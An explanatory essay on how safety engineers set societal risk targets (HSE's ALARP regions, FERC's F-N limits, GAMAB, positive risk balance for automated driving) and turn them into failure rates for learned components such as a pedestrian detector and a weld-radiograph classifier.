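# From society's risk targets to failure rates for learned components

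## Risk targets, failure rates and learned components

Engineers who build aircraft, railways, dams and chemical plants often design to a risk target, which is a limit on how often a given harm may occur. They divide this target among the parts of the system to give each part a maximum failure rate. The method suits valves and relays well. It is less clear how it suits a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and even less clear whether anyone could use it to set limits for the most capable AI models.

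SMIRK is a demonstration automatic emergency braking system for cars. Its radar detects objects on a collision course, and a trained image-recognition model uses camera images to decide whether an object is a pedestrian. If it is, the car brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives three limits on the camera component's errors. The component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images. In 99% of five-image sequences, each lasting half a second, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

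Whether a seven per cent failure rate is too high for a camera meant to keep a car from hitting people depends on facts outside the camera: how often people step into the road, whether a driver is also braking, how many images the system gets before it has to act, and how many deaths a year from such cars people are prepared to tolerate.

### Setting, splitting and showing

The question of how often the camera may fail involves three tasks. The first is to set the target for the whole car, which requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. The second is to split that target among radar, camera, brakes and driver, which is an engineering task. The third is to provide evidence that the finished camera component stays within its share.

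*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats setting a risk target, allocating requirements and testing as separate tasks, in that order. Its method helps developers argue that a trained component is safe, and it takes the acceptable risk target from domain experts or regulation. Engineers then allocate a requirement to the component, for example that a detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. They may set a less demanding requirement where a part without a trained model backs the component up, or where a human can step in. The guide explicitly assumes that the engineers defined the allocated requirements correctly. A detector can therefore pass every test while the car remains too dangerous, because someone set the target or allocated it badly.

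People often confuse choosing a target with showing that a system meets it. The complaint that nobody can test a car for a billion hours is about showing that the target is met, and doesn't address whether one death in a billion hours is the right target. Similarly, a test report showing that a detector meets its 7% limit is no evidence that 7% was the right limit.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

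In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines a hazard as a potential for harm, such as a store of flammable liquid, and risk as the chance that the hazard actually hurts someone.

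Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so the definition depends on what "tolerable" means. For HSE, a risk is tolerable when society is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that someone is controlling it properly, even if not every individual would agree to bear it. Guide 51, by contrast, treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Braun and colleagues see a gap between a society's moral ideas and any criterion that an analyst can apply to a calculation, and much of the argument over the top number is about how to turn those ideas into such a criterion.

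Regulators usually measure the risk of death in two ways. Individual risk is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. A hazard can be acceptable on one measure and unacceptable on the other. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bursting in any year, and a burst would kill all 1,000 people in the village below. Each villager's individual risk is then 1 in 100,000 a year. The *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) from FERC, the US federal regulator that oversees hydropower dams, set the limit for the most exposed person at 1 in 10,000 a year, so each villager's risk is a tenth of the limit.

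FERC uses an F-N chart for societal risk. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. FERC's limit line falls from 1 in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths to 1 in a million a year for 1,000 or more. The invented dam sits at 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times the limit and in the region that FERC calls unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances.

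A real dam can fail in more than one way, so the chart usually shows a curve instead of a point. If a partial breach with a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 would kill ten villagers, the yearly frequency of ten or more deaths becomes 6 in 100,000, because it also includes the full burst. Beyond ten deaths, the curve drops to 1 in 100,000, the frequency of the full burst alone.

Regulators choose the slope of the limit line. On FERC's line, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear limit, an example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is steeper. It is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents with a hundred, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Regulators who choose the steeper slope treat one accident with a hundred deaths as worse than a hundred accidents with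 one death each.

### Per hour, per demand, per image

A failure rate has no meaning without its unit, and comparing rates without accounting for their units can produce errors of many powers of ten. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions in four levels. It has one table for failures per demand, meaning each occasion on which the function has to act, and another for failures per hour. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both tables. At the strictest level, a function that acts only occasionally may fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. A function in frequent or continuous use may fail between one and ten times in a billion hours.

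The two limits are roughly equivalent for a function that has to act once a year, although the second number is ten thousand times smaller. If such a function fails 1 time in 10,000, it has about 1.1 failures per 100 million hours, since a year has 8,760 hours. If the same function has to act ten times an hour, it fails once in a thousand hours.

Failure rates for camera-based components can also be stated per image. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that an image classifier that fails once in 100 million images is unusable in a car that can tolerate only one failure in a billion. At SMIRK's minimum speed of ten images a second, a camera processes 36,000 images an hour and reaches 100 million in about 2,800 hours. That is 3.6 failures per 10,000 hours, about 36 times the limit for the weakest of the four IEC 61508 levels. This conversion is too harsh in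 one respect. A single misread image is not yet a failure to brake, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later.

### Random and systematic failure

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, judge failure against the required function. If a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds and takes 16, it has failed. Their slides, which follow IEC 61508, divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as wear, and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a flaw in the design, manufacture or procedures, and recurs whenever the triggering condition recurs. Programming errors are the standard example, but the category also includes a valve installed backwards or a gas detector with its cover left on. Replacing a part with an identical new one fixes a random failure but not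 a design flaw, because the new part has the same flaw.

The distinction between random and systematic failures has long determined which parts of a system get numerical failure targets. According to a note in IEC 61508, which a contributor quotes in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) reports that aircraft developers likewise allocate numerical failure limits only to hardware. For software, they choose a level of development rigour that rises with the severity of the possible consequences.

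*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the conclusion that probability has no place in the analysis of software. Software that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but that input may arrive at random, in which case the failures also occur at random. Lundteigen and Rausand accept this point. It seems right, and it narrows the standard's concern without removing it. The probability exists, but estimating it requires knowing how often the triggering input arrives, and nobody knows which input triggers a flaw that hasn't been found yet.

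### Combining failures in a fault tree

To estimate a system's failure probability from those of its parts, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the unwanted event and traces it through logic gates to its causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough. For example, an emergency brake fails to protect a pedestrian if either the radar or the camera misses the person. If the radar misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and the camera misses 2 in 100, the combined failure probability is about 3 in 100. The exact figure, if the misses are independent, is 2.98 in 100, because addition double-counts the cases in which both miss. This correction is negligible for failure rates as small as those in the IEC tables.

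An AND gate applies where several things must go wrong together. For the camera to overlook a pedestrian for a full half-second, it has to miss the person in all five images. If the chance of a miss is 7% per image and the misses are independent, the probability is 0.07 to the fifth power, or about 1.7 in a million. But consecutive images show the same person in the same light, and whatever causes the camera to miss the person in one will often do so in the next. If the misses always fall on the same pedestrians, the camera overlooks 7 in 100 of them for the whole half-second, about 40,000 times as many as if the misses were independent. The difference is due to a common cause, a single condition that makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

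### Learned components and the inputs they meet

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Pai describes the model as a function that maps each possible input to an output, and defines the component as the model, the hardware and software that run it, and any processing before and after. A learning algorithm fits the model to data, so nobody has to write, for example, the rule that separates pedestrians from lamp posts.

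Once training stops, a model of this kind is fixed. The same image gives the same answer today and next year, so an error on that image is systematic in the full sense. Yet the component can have a failure probability, for the reason that holds for ordinary software: the images arrive in some distribution. Pai writes the probability as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

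Here 1(x) equals 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right, and P(x) is the probability that x is the next input. The only randomness is in which input comes next, which P(x) describes. A hypothetical detector that receives only four kinds of scene illustrates this.

| Scene | Model's answer | Share on ordinary roads | Share near a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | right | 90% | 75% |
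| Adult at dusk | right | 7% | 14% |
| Child half hidden by a parked car | wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Person pushing a bicycle in night rain | wrong | 1% | 1% |
| **Failure probability** | | **3%** | **11%** |

The model is the same in both columns, but the failure probability nearly quadruples because the traffic differs. A learned component's failure rate therefore always depends on both the component and where it is used. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) applies this idea to trained classifiers.

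*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests separate distributions for a Californian highway and an old Italian city. It also concludes that the trained part of a system could end up with a better safety case than the conventional software, because developers of conventional software usually calculate no failure probability, whereas learning theory may one day supply bounds on a classifier's error. This depends on future methods and on knowing the operational profile.

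Language models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so the 0 or 1 in the sum becomes a probability for each input. The rest of the sum is unchanged. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. The weakest model failed 30 times, getting three chemicals wrong on every run. Another failed seven times, always on the same chemical, which it read correctly on its few other runs. The best never failed. Because errors were concentrated on particular chemicals, repeating a run on the same chemical adds less evidence than testing a new one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore put their effective sample size between 9 and 267.

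### Where the top number comes from

Some regulatory regimes have a clear criterion for accepting residual risk, while others leave developers to justify it case by case, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Risk acceptance* page. One criterion, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires operators to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, usually with a fixed upper limit on the risk. GAMAB, from the French "globalement au moins aussi bon", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Positive risk balance requires automation to cause less harm overall than the human operation it replaces. Absolute targets set a figure without reference to any predecessor, such as a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group, and critics question the choice of fraction.

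The same dispute now extends to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Under similar definitions on the European Commission page, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and its capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced such models, so the threshold rises whenever a stronger model appears.

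Some people want regulators or developers to start with a risk threshold, as is done for dams, and derive everything else from it. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Others doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities, so they prefer capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. A third proposal is to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world without the model or one where rival models are already on the market.

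## ALARP: fixed limits and a duty to reduce risk further

In Britain, there are fixed limits on the risk of death that a worker or member of the public may ordinarily bear. Below those limits, the ALARP duty to keep reducing risk applies. HSE enforces the duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable, except in formal legal documents.

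### From a court ruling to three regions

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer must weigh the size of a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if it proves that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

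The test contains no numbers. HSE supplied some after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point. In 2001 HSE extended the scheme from nuclear power to all the workplace hazards it regulates. The scheme has three regions, which HSE describes as guidelines for use with common sense.

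| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as rescue work by the emergency services. In the tolerable region, the employer must show that the risk is ALARP. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually ask for further risk reduction, although the employer still has a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable measure.

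HSE defends this mixture by pointing to the faults of simpler rules. A regulator who relied only on a ceiling for everyone's risk would often have to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. Cost-benefit analysis alone would not limit the risk one person might bear for the benefit of others. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. HSE's scheme sets a ceiling on risk, applies cost-benefit reasoning below it, and requires at least established good practice throughout.

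### How HSE chose the figures

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already ran. In the 1992 revision, it judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. A 20-year-old man at the time had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, so a job at the limit would about double his risk. The risks workers already accepted show what people put up with in return for wages, but they are weaker evidence of what an employer may fairly ask.

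Michael Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, had suggested a stricter figure of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. HSE declined to make this a limit because an operator could lower the average without making anyone safer, by counting more temporary or office staff who face little radiation.

HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter than the limit for workers, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. It noted that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, so the road comparison is a check on the limit rather than its basis. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 for the new Hinkley station. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, since designers could broadly achieve it.

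The lower boundary, 1 in a million a year, is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk of this size does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided it brings some benefit and somebody maintains the precautions. In 2001 HSE added that this risk is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

The limit for accidents with many deaths comes from the cluster of oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. After safety improvements, HSE estimated the chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries at about 1 in 5,000 a year, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable. A later study of the transport of dangerous substances used this to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents with 500 deaths. In 2001 HSE set the same frequency limit for accidents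 with 50 or more deaths. If an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, the 2001 limit is ten times stricter than the transport study's, although both derive from Canvey Island.

HSE concedes that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. These are averages, so small groups may face much higher risk, but they suggest that the duty to reduce risk further constrains most employers far more than the limits do. The case for ALARP therefore depends largely on how well the test of gross disproportion works.

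### Gross disproportion, step by step

Most employers never have to do a calculation. HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice, on the assumption that whoever established it struck the right balance between cost and risk. Calculation matters where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's view that circulated among British pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. An employer may reject a measure if

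cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Suppose 1,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, and a new safety system would cut that risk to 1 in 20,000 for 20 years. The system would avert 1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05 deaths a year, or one death over the 20 years.

The next step is to put a value on that death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial costs such as lost output. A value of this kind represents small reductions in many people's risk, not the price of a particular person's life. In 2001, when the figure was about £1 million, HSE explained that it corresponded to an average person paying £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

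Benefits that arrive later count for less. HSE discounts ordinary costs and benefits by 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits by an effective 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, an annex to a consultation on accident reporting, uses the same two rates. The safety system's benefits of £113,200 a year total about £1.97 million over 20 years, discounted at 1.5% a year from the second year on.

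Finally, the employer multiplies the benefit by the disproportion factor. HSE's rule of thumb, which dates from its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. With a factor of 3, the employer must install the system unless it costs more than about £5.9 million. For risks to the public, the rule of thumb is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. If the 1,000 people were residents, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be at the limit for the public, and a factor of 10 would raise the most the employer must spend to £19.7 million.

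According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazard sites, employers must subtract what a measure saves them, for example in replacing plant, from its cost before making this comparison. A system that costs £6.5 million but saves £1 million has a net cost of £5.5 million, so the workers' employer would have to install it. Employers may not reject a measure on the grounds that they cannot afford it, or use the cost of a deluxe version when a standard one would do.

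Two of the inputs have a weaker basis than the arithmetic suggests. The disproportion factor has no official value, since the courts have never defined one and HSE has no algorithm for it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered major chemical sites. It mentioned an upper value of 10 and said that the factor should rise with the risk, but not how fast. The value of a prevented death began partly as a political choice. In the late 1980s the Department of Transport proposed £500,000, at the bottom of the range that research supported, because it did not want to depart too far from the figure that government and the public already accepted.

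### A classifier of weld radiographs

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to a learned component. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. Their model sorts radiographs (X-ray images) of steel welds into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small gas pockets) and lack of penetration (missing weld metal). Earlier work had already shown that a model can do this, so they ask when an operator should rely on one.

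Model risk here means the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. For each true state of a weld, it is calculated by multiplying the probability of each output by the cost of what follows, then adding the results. An inspector costs £350 per radiograph. Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If nobody repairs a lack of penetration, about three quarters of the resulting failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000 each. The other quarter are major, such as ruptures, and average £240,000, which brings the overall average to about £97,500. An unrepaired crack costs half that overall average, and unrepaired porosity costs a tenth of it.

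They tested the model on 246 radiographs, and it classified 231 correctly.

| Model's answer | 77 sound welds | 64 cracked welds | 45 porous welds | 60 welds lacking penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 72 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Cracking | 1 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

They then compared three strategies. Under the manual strategy, an inspector examines every radiograph. Under the automated one, the operator repairs whatever the model flags. Under the hybrid, an inspector checks only the welds that the model labels as cracked or lacking penetration. The expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures, are:

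| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | **£44** |
| Cracking | **£1,350** | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | **£850** | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | **£3,350** | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because it avoids routine inspection and many needless repairs, while manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect. Full automation is not the cheapest for any weld state. The best strategy for a whole project depends on the share of welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. If every defect is a crack, that threshold rises to 87.2%.

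The model got all 60 radiographs showing lack of penetration right, but 60 successes cannot rule out an occasional miss. Di Francesco and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation that starts with all four answers equally likely and updates on the test results, which leaves a 1 in 64 chance that the model calls such a weld sound. At £97,500 per failure, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost. The shortage of test images therefore raises the expected cost of using the model, as its known errors do. On the same assumptions, 600 correct answers out of 600 would bring the automated cost down to about £3,160, below the cost of manual inspection.

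The study also estimates the value of further testing. For a project with 100 radiographs that show lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible test result would change the choice of strategy.

The comparison assumes that human inspectors never make a mistake. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the model. The assumption matters a good deal because, with the costs they use, an inspector who passed about 4% of cracked welds as sound would do no better on them than the fully automated model.

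A more serious problem is that the study weighs costs and benefits equally. It treats model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the Edwards test, an employer may have to pay for a measure even if it costs more than its benefit. If the failure costs represented only harm to people and were weighted by a factor of 3, the share of sound welds needed to justify the hybrid would rise from 87% to about 95% for a project where every defect is a crack. The method can include this factor, but some operators would then have to choose a different strategy.

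### Limits on total risk applied to single hazards

HSE's limits on individual risk apply to a person's total risk from every hazard, but analysts often compare them with the risk from a single accident scenario. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe this mistake in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, based on their experience as safety consultants to hazardous industries. If a chemical site has ten hazards and each exposes the same worker to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death, each appears just tolerable, but the worker's total risk is about 1 in 100 a year.

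Analysts can also set limits that are too strict. Some divide the limit for individual risk by ten because ten people are exposed, although one person's risk does not depend on how many others share it. The operator may then pay for a highly reliable safety system that the site does not need.

To set a target for one scenario, Stanley and colleagues follow an industry habit of dividing the limit by ten, because a site may have about ten similar accident scenarios. For workers, this lowers the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. They then aim for the middle of the tolerable region on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year. Dividing the limit corrects the basic error, but the ten is a convention, and they acknowledge that it will often be wrong. At a site with 30 such scenarios, each at the reduced limit, a worker exposed to all of them would face three times the original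 limit.

HSE's own wording is part of the problem. Stanley and colleagues count every hazard a person meets, at work and at home. But HSE defined its limit for the public as the risk from any single large plant, so someone who lives between two plants could face twice the limit of 1 in 10,000 without either operator breaching it. A limit is of little use to an engineer until someone states which hazards it covers.

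### Calculations that excuse inaction

Critics of cost-benefit analysis worry that employers will use it to justify doing nothing. The employer usually supplies the cost estimate, which HSE warned in 1992 "may well be exaggerated". Estimates of the risk of rare accidents are even less certain, and some in HSE's 1992 document could be ten times too high. If the true risk to the 1,000 workers were 1 in 100,000 a year, halving it would avert a tenth of a death, and the most their employer would have to spend would fall from £5.9 million to about £590,000. An employer who preferred the lower risk estimate could refuse a £2 million system that would be compulsory under the higher one.

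HSE responds that it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a measure, or as a reason to fall below existing good practice. It also says that employers should vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion holds, particularly when they want to reject a measure. In the example it would not hold, so the employer would not have shown gross disproportion. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* points out that valuing prevented deaths consistently can increase safety work in some areas and reduce it in others.

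These answers are convincing for a boiler or a scaffold, where good practice sets a minimum standard that no calculation can lower. They are weaker for new technology, where HSE accepts that good practice may not exist and that employers may have to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. Frontier AI models and many learned components are in this position, so decisions about them have to rely on that analysis more than HSE would normally allow.

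### No failure rate for a component

ALARP alone does not give an engineer a failure budget for a camera or a valve. For major chemical sites, HSE reduced the duty to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For a braking system like SMIRK, answers to the first might include a second camera, more training images of pedestrians at night and a lower top speed. Answering the second would decide which of these measures to adopt, and the camera's miss rate would be a result of those decisions.

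That rate would also depend on local prices. Suppose two plants each expose 1,000 workers to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. A system that halves this risk costs £4 million at the newer plant and £8 million at the older one, where it is harder to fit. With a ceiling of £5.9 million, only the newer plant has to install it. Its workers then face a risk of 1 in 20,000, while workers at the older plant still face 1 in 10,000, yet both risks are ALARP. HSE accepts outcomes like this and says it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older plant up to modern standards.

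HSE would regard the lack of a fixed number as a strength. A duty without one lets employers choose their own methods and requires them to reconsider when better ones appear. In 1992 HSE wrote that both regulators and industry saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. Regulators in other countries have chosen different limits, which lends this view some support.

HSE recognised that, without a precise disproportion factor, it is hard to say where to stop if safety improves smoothly with spending. It expected this to matter little, because most safety spending comes in steps, such as fitting a second valve, or reaches a point where returns fall sharply, and the decision is then usually easy. Improving a trained model may not work this way, since a developer can always add another thousand images for a slightly lower error rate. For such components, ALARP gives a reason to keep reducing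 risk but no clear place to stop, which is why some safety arguments for trained models pair it with a numerical target.

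## GAMAB and positive risk balance: comparison with what is replaced

Engineers can base the risk target for a new system on the risk of the one it replaces. If one passenger dies per billion passenger-kilometres on a metro line, the death rate on its replacement must be no higher. Unlike ALARP, this comparison gives engineers a rate that they can divide among brakes, signals and doors. But the rate depends heavily on which old system they choose and how they count its harm.

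### GAMAB on the railways

French law applies GAMAB to metros and trams. Under a 2003 decree, the comparison was with existing systems that provide a comparable service, and it covered passengers, staff and third parties. An advisory annex to EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes GAMAB, ALARP and MEM without recommending one over the others. MEM bases its target on natural death rates.

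The word "overall" lets designers accept more risk from one hazard in exchange for less from another. Suppose an old metro line averages 0.6 deaths a year from falls onto the track and 0.4 from collisions. Its driverless replacement has platform doors and averages 0.1 and 0.7. The total drops from 1.0 to 0.8, so the new line passes, even though collisions now kill more people. If a new design had to be at least as safe as the old one on every hazard, few designs that differ much from their predecessors would pass.

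The unit matters too. If the new line carries twice as many passengers over the same distance, a limit per passenger-kilometre allows two deaths a year where a limit per year allows one.

If a new system only has to match its predecessor, a dangerous system can be replaced by another dangerous one. The EU's common safety method for railways, Regulation 402/2013, prevents this by restricting the choice of reference system. The old system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. These restrictions bring back the judgement about acceptable safety that a comparison seemed to avoid. A technology with no predecessor also has no reference system, a difficulty that affects the use of marginal risk for frontier AI as well.

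### From the German ethics commission to "competent and careful"

In 2016 the German government set up an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio. In its 2017 report, the commission made licensing automated systems conditional on a positive balance of risks compared with human driving. It accepted that some accidents would remain, but didn't consider them a reason to keep the technology off the road if the balance was clearly positive.

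Positive risk balance is slightly stricter than GAMAB because the new system must be safer than what it replaces, not just as safe. A railway applying GAMAB compares one engineered system with another, but a carmaker applying positive risk balance has to compare its product with millions of human drivers, including some who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

International regulators have since settled on a better-than-average driver as the comparator. The UN's 2020 rules for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h referred to a "competent and careful" human driver. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News (2026) reported that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, with audited safety management and continuous monitoring after launch.

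The new UN rules, draft Regulation 185, are not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Even then, it will not set a numerical target for manufacturers. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Under a proposed amendment to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver achieves. No single approach would count as better than another, so two companies could derive different targets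 for the same car.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also let manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, based on accident data and on how competent, careful people drive, although they give a figure per hour as an example. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, describes a small-series scheme under these rules that capped registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 and lifted the cap for cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The amendment kept the comparison with human drivers.

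Britain has gone furthest in spelling out the comparison. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which the Department for Transport published in June, sets out ten draft principles for applying the Act. The consultation on them ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

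The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met it, police records are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised a vehicle. *Automated vehicles* relies instead on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. That step is open to doubt for a learned component, because a car can drive an examiner's route without fault and still misread a rare scene that no examiner thought to include.

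### Deriving a number from crash statistics

Engineers at BMW turned the German principle into a working method, which they published in 2022 and in 2023 extended to every stage of development. They borrowed its framework from European drug approval, where regulators must also weigh benefits against harms before much evidence exists. They left out the monetary cost of accidents based on their reading of the ethics commission's report, so the method has no counterpart to ALARP's test of gross disproportion.

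Their sample system drives a car on German motorways at up to 130 km/h. The measure of safety is the average distance between collisions:

d = m ÷ n

Here m is the distance that cars cover in a year and n is the number of collisions of a given severity. The automated car has to drive farther between such collisions than human drivers do.

Counting the collisions requires judgement. The engineers included every motorway collision involving a passenger car, whoever was to blame, because courts often disagree with the police about fault. They also included crashes at 180 km/h, because a system limited to 130 km/h prevents some of them. Similarly, a system that never changes lanes avoids the crashes that drivers cause by changing lanes. Crashes in heavy snow, when the system would be off, should be excluded, but the national statistics are not detailed enough to identify them. The distance driven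 is also uncertain, because the last detailed survey of car mileage on German motorways dates from 2014 and the engineers extrapolated from the growth in all traffic.

The result varied between 591 million and 782 million kilometres per fatal collision, depending on the year. Two companies that based the same system on different years could have had targets a third apart. To avoid this, the method averages five years and then adds a margin of two standard deviations:

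target = average + 2 × standard deviation

If the average were 680 million kilometres and the standard deviation 72 million, the target would be one fatal collision per 824 million kilometres. The engineers recommend a further safety factor to account for uncertain sensor data and expert guesses. They mention the factor of 10 that drug regulators apply to doses, and would reduce their own factor as evidence accumulates. A factor of 2 would raise the target to about 1.65 billion kilometres, and a factor of 10 to 8.24 billion.

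The margin can therefore matter far more than the baseline, and its size is partly a policy choice. A margin of two standard deviations reflects the variation between single years. The uncertainty in a five-year average is smaller, about 32 million kilometres in this example if the years vary independently. A margin of twice that would give a target of 744 million kilometres.

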